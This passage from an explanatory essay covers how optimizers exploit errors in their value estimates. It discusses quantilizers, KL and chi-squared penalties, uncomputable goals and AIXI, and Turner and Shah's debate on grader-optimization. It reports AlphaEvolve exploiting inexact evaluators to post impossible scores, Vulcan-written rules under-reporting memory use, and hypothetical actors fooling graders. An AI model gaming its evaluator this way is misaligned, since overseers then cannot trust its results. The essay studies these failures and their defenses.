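An agent with no usable w can limit its search instead. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the options by their estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

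Let p(x) be the probability of an option under the base distribution. The quantilizer removes the options below the cut-off and scales up the rest, so it never chooses x with a probability above p(x)/q. Now let C(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the amount by which the estimate is too high. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most

Σ (p(x)/q) × C(x) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution).

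A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm at most 100 times that of its base distribution. If a person would cause a certain accident one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's actions would cause it at most one time in 10,000. The agent doesn't need information about what the harm is or which options cause it.

The million designs from the earlier example show the trade-off. All but one are worth between 99 and 100, and their estimates are exact. The remaining design is worth 91 but has the highest estimate.

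| q | Designs to pick from | Average loss compared with the best design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 0.004 | 4,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 9 |

The best q is about 0.004, but an agent could work that out only if it knew how common and how bad the overestimates were.

Picking the best of 100 random draws can multiply expected cost by at most 100, the same limit as for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the estimates are normally distributed, the option picked this way has an estimate 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer. No method can achieve a higher average than the quantilizer without making some option more than 100 times as likely as it is in a single random draw, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-ranked options as much probability as that limit allows.

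The proof needs a cost that is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee becomes much weaker if the estimate can be too low by up to some amount c. Suppose the agent underestimates 99% of options by 1 and overestimates the other 1% by 99. The average error is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer may pick only from the overestimated options and get 99 less than it expects. If underestimates have no limit but overestimates do, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

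Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks. In one, a car should drive over a hill to a finish line, but it is rewarded for how far right it is, and a program that maximizes this reward parks the car on the hill. In another, a hopping robot is rewarded for how far it leans forward, and the maximizer makes it lean until it falls. The third is a pinball game in which the maximizer traps the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

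MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the limit at 100, but the agent then gains much less. For a plan with 1,000 independent, equally important steps, choosing from the top 1% of plans raises the total estimate by about 84 times the standard deviation of one step, while quantilizing each step separately raises it by about 2,700 times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that costs at different times are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

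The limit of 1/q also applies to good options. If one in a billion of the plans a person might try would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most one time in ten million, even if its estimates are perfect.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit search with a penalty. They train the model to maximize

average Û − β × KL,

where a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the original one. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(Û/β). Khalaf and colleagues describe a way to approximate this without further training, which is to choose the best of n answers with n itself drawn at random from a Poisson distribution.

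Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true values have no upper limit. They also prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average estimate with a KL divergence close to zero.

One can construct such a policy by picking a threshold t, raising the total probability of answers with estimates above t to 10/t, and scaling down the rest by a common factor. The answers above t then contribute at least 10 to the average estimate. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were originally.

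| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the original probability was t⁻³ | KL if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

The penalty almost disappears with the heavy tail (third column) but not with the light tail, where any policy that raises the average estimate by 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6. At the higher threshold, 99.999% of the heavy-tailed policy's answers come from the original model's usual range. If the true values are light-tailed, the average true value therefore hardly changes, even though the average estimate rises by 10 or more.

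The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think whether training finds them depends on its details. They also searched for text that would maximize the score from a real reward model. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against the problem in current reward models, though a stronger search might find worse cases.

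Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the estimate, but this creates a new error if the true value also has extremes. For instance, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

A KL penalty also excludes good policies that are far from the original one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies on an ordinary reward model and on a deliberately pessimistic one. Removing the penalty made results much worse with the ordinary model. The penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic model, and some good policies had a KL divergence that the penalty would have ruled out.

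### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty based on chi-squared divergence has a firmer justification. Let δ² be the average squared error under the base distribution. The left-hand side below is the earlier limit on the expected error after a search. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, so for any positive β

√((1 + χ²) × δ²) ≤ (β/2)(1 + χ²) + δ²/(2β).

The right-hand side is a limit on the error for a whole way of choosing, so it can play the role of w. An agent that maximizes its average estimate minus (β/2)χ² is therefore a pessimist, and the proof at the start of this section applies. Compared with any other way of choosing, it loses at most twice that method's w, which is

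β(1 + χ²) + δ²/β.

With the best β this equals 2δ√(1 + χ²). For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.02, the agent does at most 0.2 worse than picking at random from the truly best 4% of answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this link between chi-squared divergence and pessimism in training, and Huang and colleagues apply it to choosing among sampled answers. They prove that no method can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor, and that best-of-n sampling sometimes can't match that worst case for any n.

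The KL penalty lets high estimates raise an answer's probability much more than the chi-squared penalty does. Suppose estimates range from 0 to 20β. Under a KL penalty, the probability of an answer with the highest estimate can grow e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as much as that of an answer with the lowest. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor for each answer rises linearly with its estimate, and no answer becomes more than 21 times as likely as before.

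To use the method, the agent draws answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated value. The number of draws it needs is roughly proportional to the range of the estimates divided by β. Extra draws don't make the method optimize the estimate more strongly, so they can't push the true value below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues compared this with taking the best of 8,192 answers to GSM8K problems. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the original language model, Phi-3-Mini.

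| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method prevented harm from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant, and the results are for the best β. In practice, the right β depends on δ and on how common good answers are, and an agent may not know either.

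Chi-squared penalties can also stop a search too soon. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) drew up to 1,024 answers per prompt and found that the chi-squared method stopped improving early, even where the reward model was still informative. Their alternative adjusts to each prompt, behaving like the chi-squared method when many answers score close to the maximum and more like the KL method, which searches harder for exceptional answers, when high scores are rare. It reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline of best-of-n. But its level of caution depends only on the estimated rewards, which can't show whether the rare high scores are accurate. With fewer than about 50 answers, its measure of how closely scores cluster near the maximum can also be unreliable.

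### The price of caution

All these methods give up some true value when the estimates are good. Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed 10 or an option with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3. With β = 2, the uncertain option scores 15 − 2 × 3 = 9, so a pessimistic agent takes the 10. If the mean and standard deviation are right, it gives up 5 on average. Pessimism makes sense when there is reason to doubt the agent's model, or when a bad outcome would be so bad that a good average doesn't make up for it.

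The value lost to a pessimistic penalty also depends on how often the agent chooses. Over a thousand small, independent decisions, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so a large penalty on each decision wastes a lot of value. Luck doesn't cancel out when many decisions share the same errors, or when the agent makes a single irreversible choice.

A cautious agent may also lose to an incautious competitor. Suppose two firms compete for one contract and the rival's design is worth 12. A safe design worth 10 never wins, while a risky one with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 wins about 16% of the time. If losing narrowly is as bad as losing badly, the firm's true objective is its chance of winning, so the risky design is the better choice.

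One reply is that incautious competitors maximize their estimated results, which may not improve their actual results. On GSM8K, for example, relying on the reward model alone gave worse results than also using the penalty. Caution is a competitive advantage when errors show up this quickly.

This reply is weaker when errors are rare and severe. Suppose hard search raises a firm's income by 10% a year but carries a 2% annual risk of disaster. After ten years, about 82 of 100 such firms will have avoided disaster and will earn 2.6 times their original income, so their rivals' caution will look like a mistake. If the disaster ruins only the firm, investors who own shares in all 100 still come out ahead, so the risk may be worth taking. If it mainly harms outsiders, the firms' profits don't reflect the damage, and competition favours firms that take too much risk. Liability for the damage, or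 limits that bind every competitor, would change that, while one firm's restraint would protect outsiders only from that firm.

A cautious firm can also compete by reducing its uncertainty. In the example with a certain 10, if more data halved the other option's standard deviation and left its mean at 15, that option's score would rise from 9 to 12 and the firm would choose it. The firm then gets most of the benefit of boldness, but it has to pay for the data and may lose time to a rival that doesn't wait.

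## Goals that no finite computation can settle

An agent whose objective U is uncomputable can't get data about the true value of its options, whereas a firm can buy some. The agent can't correct a surrogate with test results or calculate the trust-region ratio, because both require the value of U at tested points. It also can't measure its errors on a sample, so it has no data for setting a pessimistic penalty.

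Limiting the search still helps. A quantilizer's limit on expected cost holds even if nobody can compute the cost, but the agent needs some other reason to think that the base distribution is safe. Any stronger guarantee depends on what the agent can prove about how its estimates relate to U.

### Programs that halt and programs that don't

Suppose each option is a computer program whose value depends on whether it ever halts. The agent can run a program for as long as it likes, but not forever.

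If a program is worth 1 when it halts and 0 otherwise, the agent can give every program a score of 0 and raise it to 1 when the program halts. The score is a lower bound on U that can only rise. As with refitting, the agent loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option. No option is overestimated, so even a long search can't find one that is. A pessimistic agent's statistical lower bounds are weaker, because they may be too high for a few options in a million and a long search can find those few.

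The agent can still miss good options. Suppose one program has produced a value of 2 so far and will eventually reach a total of 9, while another has produced 3 and will produce nothing more. The agent picks the second and ends up with 6 less than the first would have given it. If it found the second program only late in its search, the longer search raised the guaranteed value of its choice from 2 to 3 but lowered the true value from 9 to 3.

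Now suppose a program is worth 1 if it *never* halts. Each program's score starts at 1 and falls to 0 if it halts, so the agent can be sure only of the zeros. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs halt within a million steps, 99 halt later, and one never halts. After running each program for a million steps, the agent has 100 programs with a score of 1, and 99 of them are worthless.

Running them longer would remove some of the 99, but no general method can calculate how long is enough. If one could, the agent could solve the halting problem by running each program for that long. A single line of code can also outlast any practical limit by counting to 10¹⁰⁰ before it stops.

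The agent can prove that some programs never halt, for instance because they repeat a loop with no exit. If it accepts only programs with such a proof, its scores are again never too high. But no reliable proof method works for every program that never halts, so this rule excludes some good options.

Finally, let each option be a set of ten programs that is worth 1 if an odd number of them halt and 0 otherwise. The score starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 each time a program halts, so it changes at most ten times and is correct after the last change. But while any program is still running, the agent can't be sure of the score without a proof, and a search for high scores will find some that later fall to 0.

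In Leike and Hutter's terms, an objective is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce lower bounds that rise to its true value, and *upper semicomputable* if a program can produce upper bounds that fall to it. It is *limit computable* if an anytime algorithm's estimates converge to it, even if they move up and down on the way. The value of the ten-program set is limit computable. This guarantee is weak because an algorithm could output arbitrary values for a billion years and still converge.

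### Where AIXI falls

AIXI's forecasts can rise or fall as the agent finds more programs, even though each forecast is a ratio of two sums that only grow. To forecast a reward, the agent divides the total weight of the programs that predict its history followed by the reward by the total weight of those that predict its history. Suppose these weights are 0.004 and 0.008 so far, for a forecast of 50%. If the agent then finds a program of weight 0.008 that predicts the history but no reward, the forecast falls to 25%. If it finds another of weight 0.008 that predicts both, the forecast returns to 50%. Because some programs run forever without output, the agent can never rule out every program that might still change the forecast.

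Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal for a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it can't guide practical research. They prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the agent's choice may never settle. An agent that accepts an action within ε of the best can avoid this by switching only when another action's estimate is higher by more than ε. It stops switching once the estimates have nearly converged.

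The other difficulty is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures where the environment never stops producing observations. Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 1, after which the environment has a 90% chance of stopping. The original definition assigns the action a value of 0.1, while a *recursive* definition, which adds up rewards as they arrive, assigns it a value of 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that the recursive definition, rather than the original, correctly maximizes expected reward.

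For agents that discount future rewards, Leike and Hutter's results are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly optimal choice | Choice within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI, recursive definition | Not computable, perhaps not limit computable | Limit computable, not computable |
| Agent that knows its true environment | Limit computable | Computable |

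(The negative results for AIXI assume a particular programming language for the environments.)

The recursive version therefore has an anytime algorithm that eventually makes nearly optimal choices. But the theorem doesn't bound the regret of earlier choices, and the agent can't tell when its choices have become nearly optimal.

### Whether a goal needs a computable utility function

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent doesn't need to be able to compute its utility function. A program that computes one has to read a description of the world, print the utility to any required accuracy and stop. It reads only finitely many details before it stops, so the remaining details can change the utility only slightly. Some simple preferences don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes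 a button and −10 if it never does. In a world where it never pushes the button, the program could never stop, because a later push could still change the utility from −10 to 10.

Demski instead proposes that the agent assign expected values directly to events and update them as it learns. For example, it might begin with a 50% chance that it never pushes the button, a 25% chance that it pushes on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on. The expected value starts at 0, falls to about −3.3 after one day without a push and to about −7.8 after three. The agent can calculate this without evaluating a whole world. Since pushing the button is worth 10, it would push immediately.

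A reviewer who commented under the essay doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and objects that the expected values can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The agent can only approach that number from below, by running more programs for longer.

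*Logical induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. Demski points out that it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt. If waiting always makes the button slightly more valuable, an agent that uses this method could wait forever while remaining confident that it will push the button eventually. Its estimate of its policy's value could stay near 10 although the true value is −10, and no observation would ever refute that estimate.

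An agent can act coherently on a goal it can't compute, as Demski argues. But coherence doesn't make the agent's estimates accurate, so the agent can still choose a policy whose value it greatly overestimates.

### Scores that are never too high

Mathematicians often use guaranteed lower bounds in practice. One problem asks how closely a certain kind of curve can resemble a flat-topped block. The curve is the *autoconvolution* of a non-negative function f, which combines f with a reversed and shifted copy of itself:

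g(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

The score is the integral of g² divided by the product of g's integral and g's maximum. Nobody can check every function, but *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that any valid f with a score of r proves that the best possible score is at least r.

This works only if the score of f is accurate. Suppose f is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Then g is a triangle with a height of 1, and the true score of f is 2/3. If a program instead adds up the values of g at 0, 1 and 2, which are 0, 1 and 0, it gets a score of 1, the highest possible. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) avoids this error by using step functions, whose autoconvolutions consist of straight segments. A segment of width Δ that runs from height u to height v contributes exactly Δ(u² + uv + v²)/3 to the integral of g².

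AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helped raise the best lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.961, and *ImprovEvolve* (2026) raised it to 0.96258 by starting from AlphaEvolve's function. The latest function is known to be at most 0.038 below the optimum only because a theorem limits the score to 1.

Rounding can also push a score above its true value. *Interval arithmetic* prevents this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses this method and exact fractions to prove limits on what any function can achieve in two related problems.

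### How AlphaEvolve exploited inexact scores

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs, scores the results with an evaluator, and bases new programs on the best ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematics problems. In most cases, each program was a search method with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model could lead to a search through millions of candidates. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found faults in the scoring instead of genuine solutions.

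In the first problem tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx over all shifts t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the total area under f. A theorem limits this score to 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator approximated the integrals numerically. In every run, AlphaEvolve eventually exploited errors in this approximation by producing a highly irregular function that scored above 0.411.

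Numerical integration usually samples a function at selected points, so it can miss a narrow spike between them. If the evaluator missed 10% of the area but calculated the overlap correctly, it would divide by 0.81 instead of 1, and a true score of 0.37 would appear as 0.46. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths, which worked well on similar problems.

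Another fault came from how the evaluator filled the gaps between correct results. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network for every possible share of connections. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of connections, joined the points with straight lines, and gave a higher score for a smaller area under the lines.

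Each point was valid, but the lines between points could fall below the true minimum. For example, one network has half of all possible connections and no triangles, and another has two thirds of the connections and 22.2% of the possible triangles. At 60% of the connections, the line between them is at 13.3%, below the true minimum of 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines made the area under them as small as possible, and its total area was smaller than the proved minimum.

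Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score using the known fact that the true curve never falls as connections increase and never has a slope above 3. If a network has connection share p and triangle share t, the minimum is therefore at most t to the left of p, and at most t + 3 × (distance from p) to the right. The new evaluator used the lowest of these limits at each position. With only the two example networks, it would set a correct but loose limit of 22.2% on the minimum at 60% connections. The score no longer gave credit for unproven area, and AlphaEvolve then approached the correct curve.

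In both cases, the scores exposed the fault because they beat a proved limit. An inflated score below the limit would have been harder to notice. On other problems, the team took precautions against similar faults:

| Task | Possible fault | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Make cylinders touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors | Check that they touch inside a fixed cube |
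| Find a polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distances | Points can crowd together so that distances look equal | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Place points without forming certain convex polygons | Rounding can misclassify points that nearly coincide or lie on a line | Reject these arrangements |
| Make many lines pass through many points | Rounding can hide whether a line passes through a point | Use whole-number coordinates and rational lines |

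Precautions can exclude good options as well. Some arrangements of points and lines, for example, can't exist on a whole-number grid.

An exact evaluator is also slower. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Another problem was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlap. The team searched with rounded numbers until the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement existed nearby. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593 this way.

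A guaranteed score is sometimes only slightly lower than an estimated one. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. The team divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. Both are higher than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

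Exact arithmetic can't settle a question about a limit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers with few distinct sums and products, and found some that appeared to beat a known growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets. In a similar construction, the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/log log N, so halving the advantage of a set of about 30,000 numbers would require increasing N to about 10⁴⁷.

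Comparable accounts of numerical exploitation from 2026 are scarce, perhaps because some newer systems certify their results exactly. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a numerical method, while separate programs calculate its coefficients and check it. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) scores programs by proofs that a computer can check. In one baseline run, this exact evaluation prevented false progress, but the search didn't improve on the starting value. Of 103 programs, 88 proved that value again and 15 failed.

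Exact arithmetic also can't fix an evaluator that relies on false information. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote rules for managing a computer's cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. The rules appeared 3% to 5.1% better than a simple standard rule, partly because they under-reported how much extra memory they used.

### Checking an estimate against a better one

An agent that can't evaluate U may still have several estimates of it that differ in quality. *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* (Li and Li, 2024) surveys multi-fidelity optimization, which combines fast, rough estimates with slower, more accurate ones. For example, engineers could screen 1,000 car designs with a one-minute simulation and test the best ten with a twenty-hour one. This would take about nine days, instead of the more than two years needed to run the twenty-hour simulation on every design.

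*Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) describes a 2012 trust-region method by March and Willcox that fits a model to the difference between accurate results and rough estimates. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports that using several levels of accuracy usually helps when accurate results are slow to compute, the rough estimates are fast enough, and the two correlate closely. Otherwise the gain may be small.

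If the most accurate level is U itself, such checks can correct overestimates as refitting does. If it is only a better estimate, the agent can at best find the option that this estimate rates highest. Its regret is then limited by the remaining errors of the best estimate, not by how well the levels agree. Comparing two levels gives

Û₁(x) − Û₂(x) = error₁(x) − error₂(x),

so any error they share cancels out. If the fast estimate is 7 too high and the slow one is 5 too high, the comparison reveals an error of only 2. An agent looking for endless programs could run each one for a thousand, a million and a billion steps. A program that halts after a trillion steps would get a score of 1 at all three levels.

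Agreement between successive estimates is much better evidence if the agent knows how fast its estimates converge. Suppose it can prove that doubling the computing time at least halves the error. If the estimate then changes by 0.1 when the time doubles, the remaining error is at most 0.1. If this bound holds for every option, the agent has a uniform error bound and loses at most 0.2 by choosing the option with the highest estimate, even though it never evaluates U.

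An agent with AIXI's objective has no such convergence rate. It can improve its estimates by considering longer programs and running them for more steps, but every level of approximation omits programs too slow for its time limit. If one of those programs describes the real environment, all the levels may produce the same bad action.

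## Whether an agent that knows its estimates are flawed would exploit them

An agent with AIXI's objective could know that its approximations leave out slow programs. More generally, an agent can understand that long searches tend to find options whose value is overestimated, and expect this of its own search. How it uses this knowledge depends on whether it wants options that are actually good or options that its estimates score highly.

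### Wanting a high score and wanting a good option

Suppose a program books holiday flats using a fixed formula that scores each listing from its photographs. One flat looks like an 8, but the program then learns that the owner used a wide-angle lens and that the flat is really worth a 5.

If the program's goal is a high score, it books the worse flat, because the formula still returns 8 for that flat and 7 for the other. It may even start looking for more listings with wide-angle photographs. If its goal is an enjoyable holiday, it treats the score only as evidence. Since it now knows why the score was high, it lowers its estimate to 5 and books the flat that scored 7.

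One of these programs, a *score-seeker*, picks the option with the highest Û(x). The other, a *goal-seeker*, treats Û(x) as one piece of evidence and picks the option with the highest posterior mean, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The two may behave identically for years, until they learn something about an error in Û.

*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) illustrates the difference with two stories about a man called Bill. In one, Bill discovers that his diamonds have been stolen from his workshop, and he thinks of ways to get them back, such as calling the police. In the other, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. Bill evaluates plans in both stories, but a favourable evaluation is his goal only in the second.

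A score-seeker can look for flats that its scoring formula overrates without tampering with the formula, as a wireheading agent would.

### Errors the agent has not noticed

The goal-seeker avoided the bad flat only because it found out about the lens. Otherwise it would have booked the same flat as the score-seeker. The agent with 5,000 fair coins did not know that its prior was wrong, so it passed over the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, even though it wanted heads and not high posterior means.

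An agent that notices most errors may still exploit one after a long search. In an earlier example, an agent chose among ten well-studied options worth 1 and 1,000 poorly studied options worth 0. Suppose a goal-seeker investigates them all and recognizes some share of the worthless ones, regardless of how high their estimates are. It then picks the option with the highest estimate among the rest.

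| Share of worthless options recognized | Worthless options left, on average | Chance of picking a worthless option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 71% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 12% |

Wanting U gives an agent a reason to look for its own errors, but not the ability to find them.

### Turner's case against maximizing over all plans

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in two 2022 essays that the agent's motive matters a great deal. The earlier essay, written with Garrett Baker, considers an AI made of an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that scores them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, it gets better at finding plans that fool the grader as it becomes more capable. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*. *Inner and outer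 alignment decompose one hard problem* (Turner, 2022) says that an agent that cares only about an objective's output doesn't care about diamonds.

Turner and Baker compare two ways a mother might reform a lazy child. She could make him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or she could make him want to work hard. At first, either child studies. But as the child who wants good evaluations gets smarter, he discovers that his model of his mother gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. Eventually he finds a strange series of scribbles that makes the model give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who wants to work hard has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

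The essay also objects to searching every possible plan. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. A program that compares them all must correctly evaluate every plan that could fool it, because it will choose any bad plan that gets the top score. Turner and Baker argue that even a grader made of people who think about each plan for 5,000 years would not be safe, since some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them return a huge number.

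Turner and Baker note that simple goals such as petting dogs or planting flowers seem to have this problem as much as complicated ones, which they take as a sign that the fault lies in the design rather than the goal. This is plausible for plans that can involve anything in the real world, but there are exceptions. Turner accepts that nothing can fool a grader that gives 1 to one exact way of chewing gum on a chair and 0 to everything else. The problem is also much milder when the set of possible actions is small. The claim therefore applies when people want a result they couldn't have specified themselves. For those cases, Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor. That is a judgement about future AI, and no theorem rules out a grader with small errors everywhere.

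Turner's alternative is an agent that holds the value itself, and Turner sketched a program for one. It begins with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes suggested by its model of the world, adopts the first that it expects to lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. It also predicts the results of its own thinking. It doesn't spend time imagining a superintelligence so persuasive that the agent would agree to build it, because imagining one wouldn't produce diamonds. Turner expects intelligent agents with almost any values to avoid fooling themselves in this way.

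Making only a few changes in each round provides little protection, because a program that makes many small improvements can still reach an extreme overestimate, like the agent that flipped 100 switches one at a time. Turner's proposal therefore depends on the agent predicting where its search will go wrong.

### Evaluating the search method

Charles Foster explained how an agent could predict that its own search would exploit errors in its estimates. A program that maximizes over all plans predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it used a particular method to generate plans. If it also made the second kind of prediction, it would expect that comparing every plan would lead it to one that its grader overrates, and it would use another method.

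The earlier example of a million designs, one of them badly overestimated, shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent draws n designs at random and picks the one with the highest estimate. It loses about 1/n on average by missing the best designs, and about 9n/1,000,000 because it may draw the overestimated one, which is worth 9 less than the best. An agent that doesn't know which design is overestimated, but has a belief about how common such designs are, can choose the n that minimizes its expected loss.

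| Agent's belief about bad designs | Designs it draws | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (correct) | 333 | 0.006 |
| One in 100 million | 3,333 | 0.03 |
| There are none | All of them | 9 |

The agent can be wrong by a factor of 100 and still lose very little. It is choosing a single number, so a search has few chances to exploit errors in the agent's judgement of the method. If the agent compared millions of search methods and chose the one with the best predicted results, it would probably choose one it greatly overestimated. An agent that has never considered that such errors might exist has no protection against them.

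### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, considered Turner's warning about graders important but doubted that an AI with its own values would be safer. In a comment under *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Shah argued that any capable AI must select strongly among plans, and that this selection may favour something slightly different from what people want. An AI that uses a grader may find plans that fool the grader, while one with its own values may have learned slightly wrong values. Shah's example is an "almost-value-child" who values difficult tasks that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

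Shah also doesn't accept that an agent is safe because it considers only two or three plans, since something must have generated them. If they resemble plans that people have already tried, that would help for a while, but eventually people will want new kinds of plans. If they come from a safe subset, someone has to define the subset and explain why the agent would stay within it. If the agent's values select them, the values may be subtly wrong. If nothing selects them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

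Shah also argues that self-monitoring could help either design. An AI that values diamonds might discover that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. With so many factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so the AI has to think carefully about whether the result would still count as diamond, to keep its search for savings from changing its concept of a diamond. Similarly, the Bill who wants to delude himself might study whether the person who felt rich after electrodes were put in his brain would still be him before going ahead.

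Shah is right that both agents can monitor themselves, but they would guard against different mistakes. Self-monitoring reduces overestimates of U only in an agent that wants U. Bill's caution protects his feeling of having diamonds but doesn't produce diamonds.

One of Turner's supporters replied that using a grader requires designers to succeed at two things, making the actor aim at the grader's output and making a grader that the actor can't fool. For an agent with values of its own, they only have to succeed at giving it the right values. Shah answered that how hard each step is matters more than how many steps there are. For example, two independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will both succeed 81% of the time, which is better than a single step with a 60% chance.

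Shah also sees an advantage in graders. If designers don't know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, a grader can favour plans that help them find out, whereas designers who instil a value have to decide what to reward during training. The supporter concluded that direct values were more promising on balance, though not obviously, and Shah considered the question open.

Much of this disagreement is about whose goal counts as U. If U is what the AI wants, Turner is right to distinguish an AI that values diamonds from one that wants high predictions. The first would reject a plan to study the diamond predictor for weaknesses, because the plan produces no diamonds, while the second would have good reason to adopt it. If U is what the designers want, an AI with slightly wrong values has a misspecified goal, and self-monitoring won't correct it because the AI has no reason to see the difference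 from U as an error.

### Self-deception and competition

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, pointed out that people already resemble the agents Turner recommends. They have their own values and never search all possible plans, yet they often fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. Turner replied that the harmful ideas mostly come from other people who design them to persuade. Dai thought many come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

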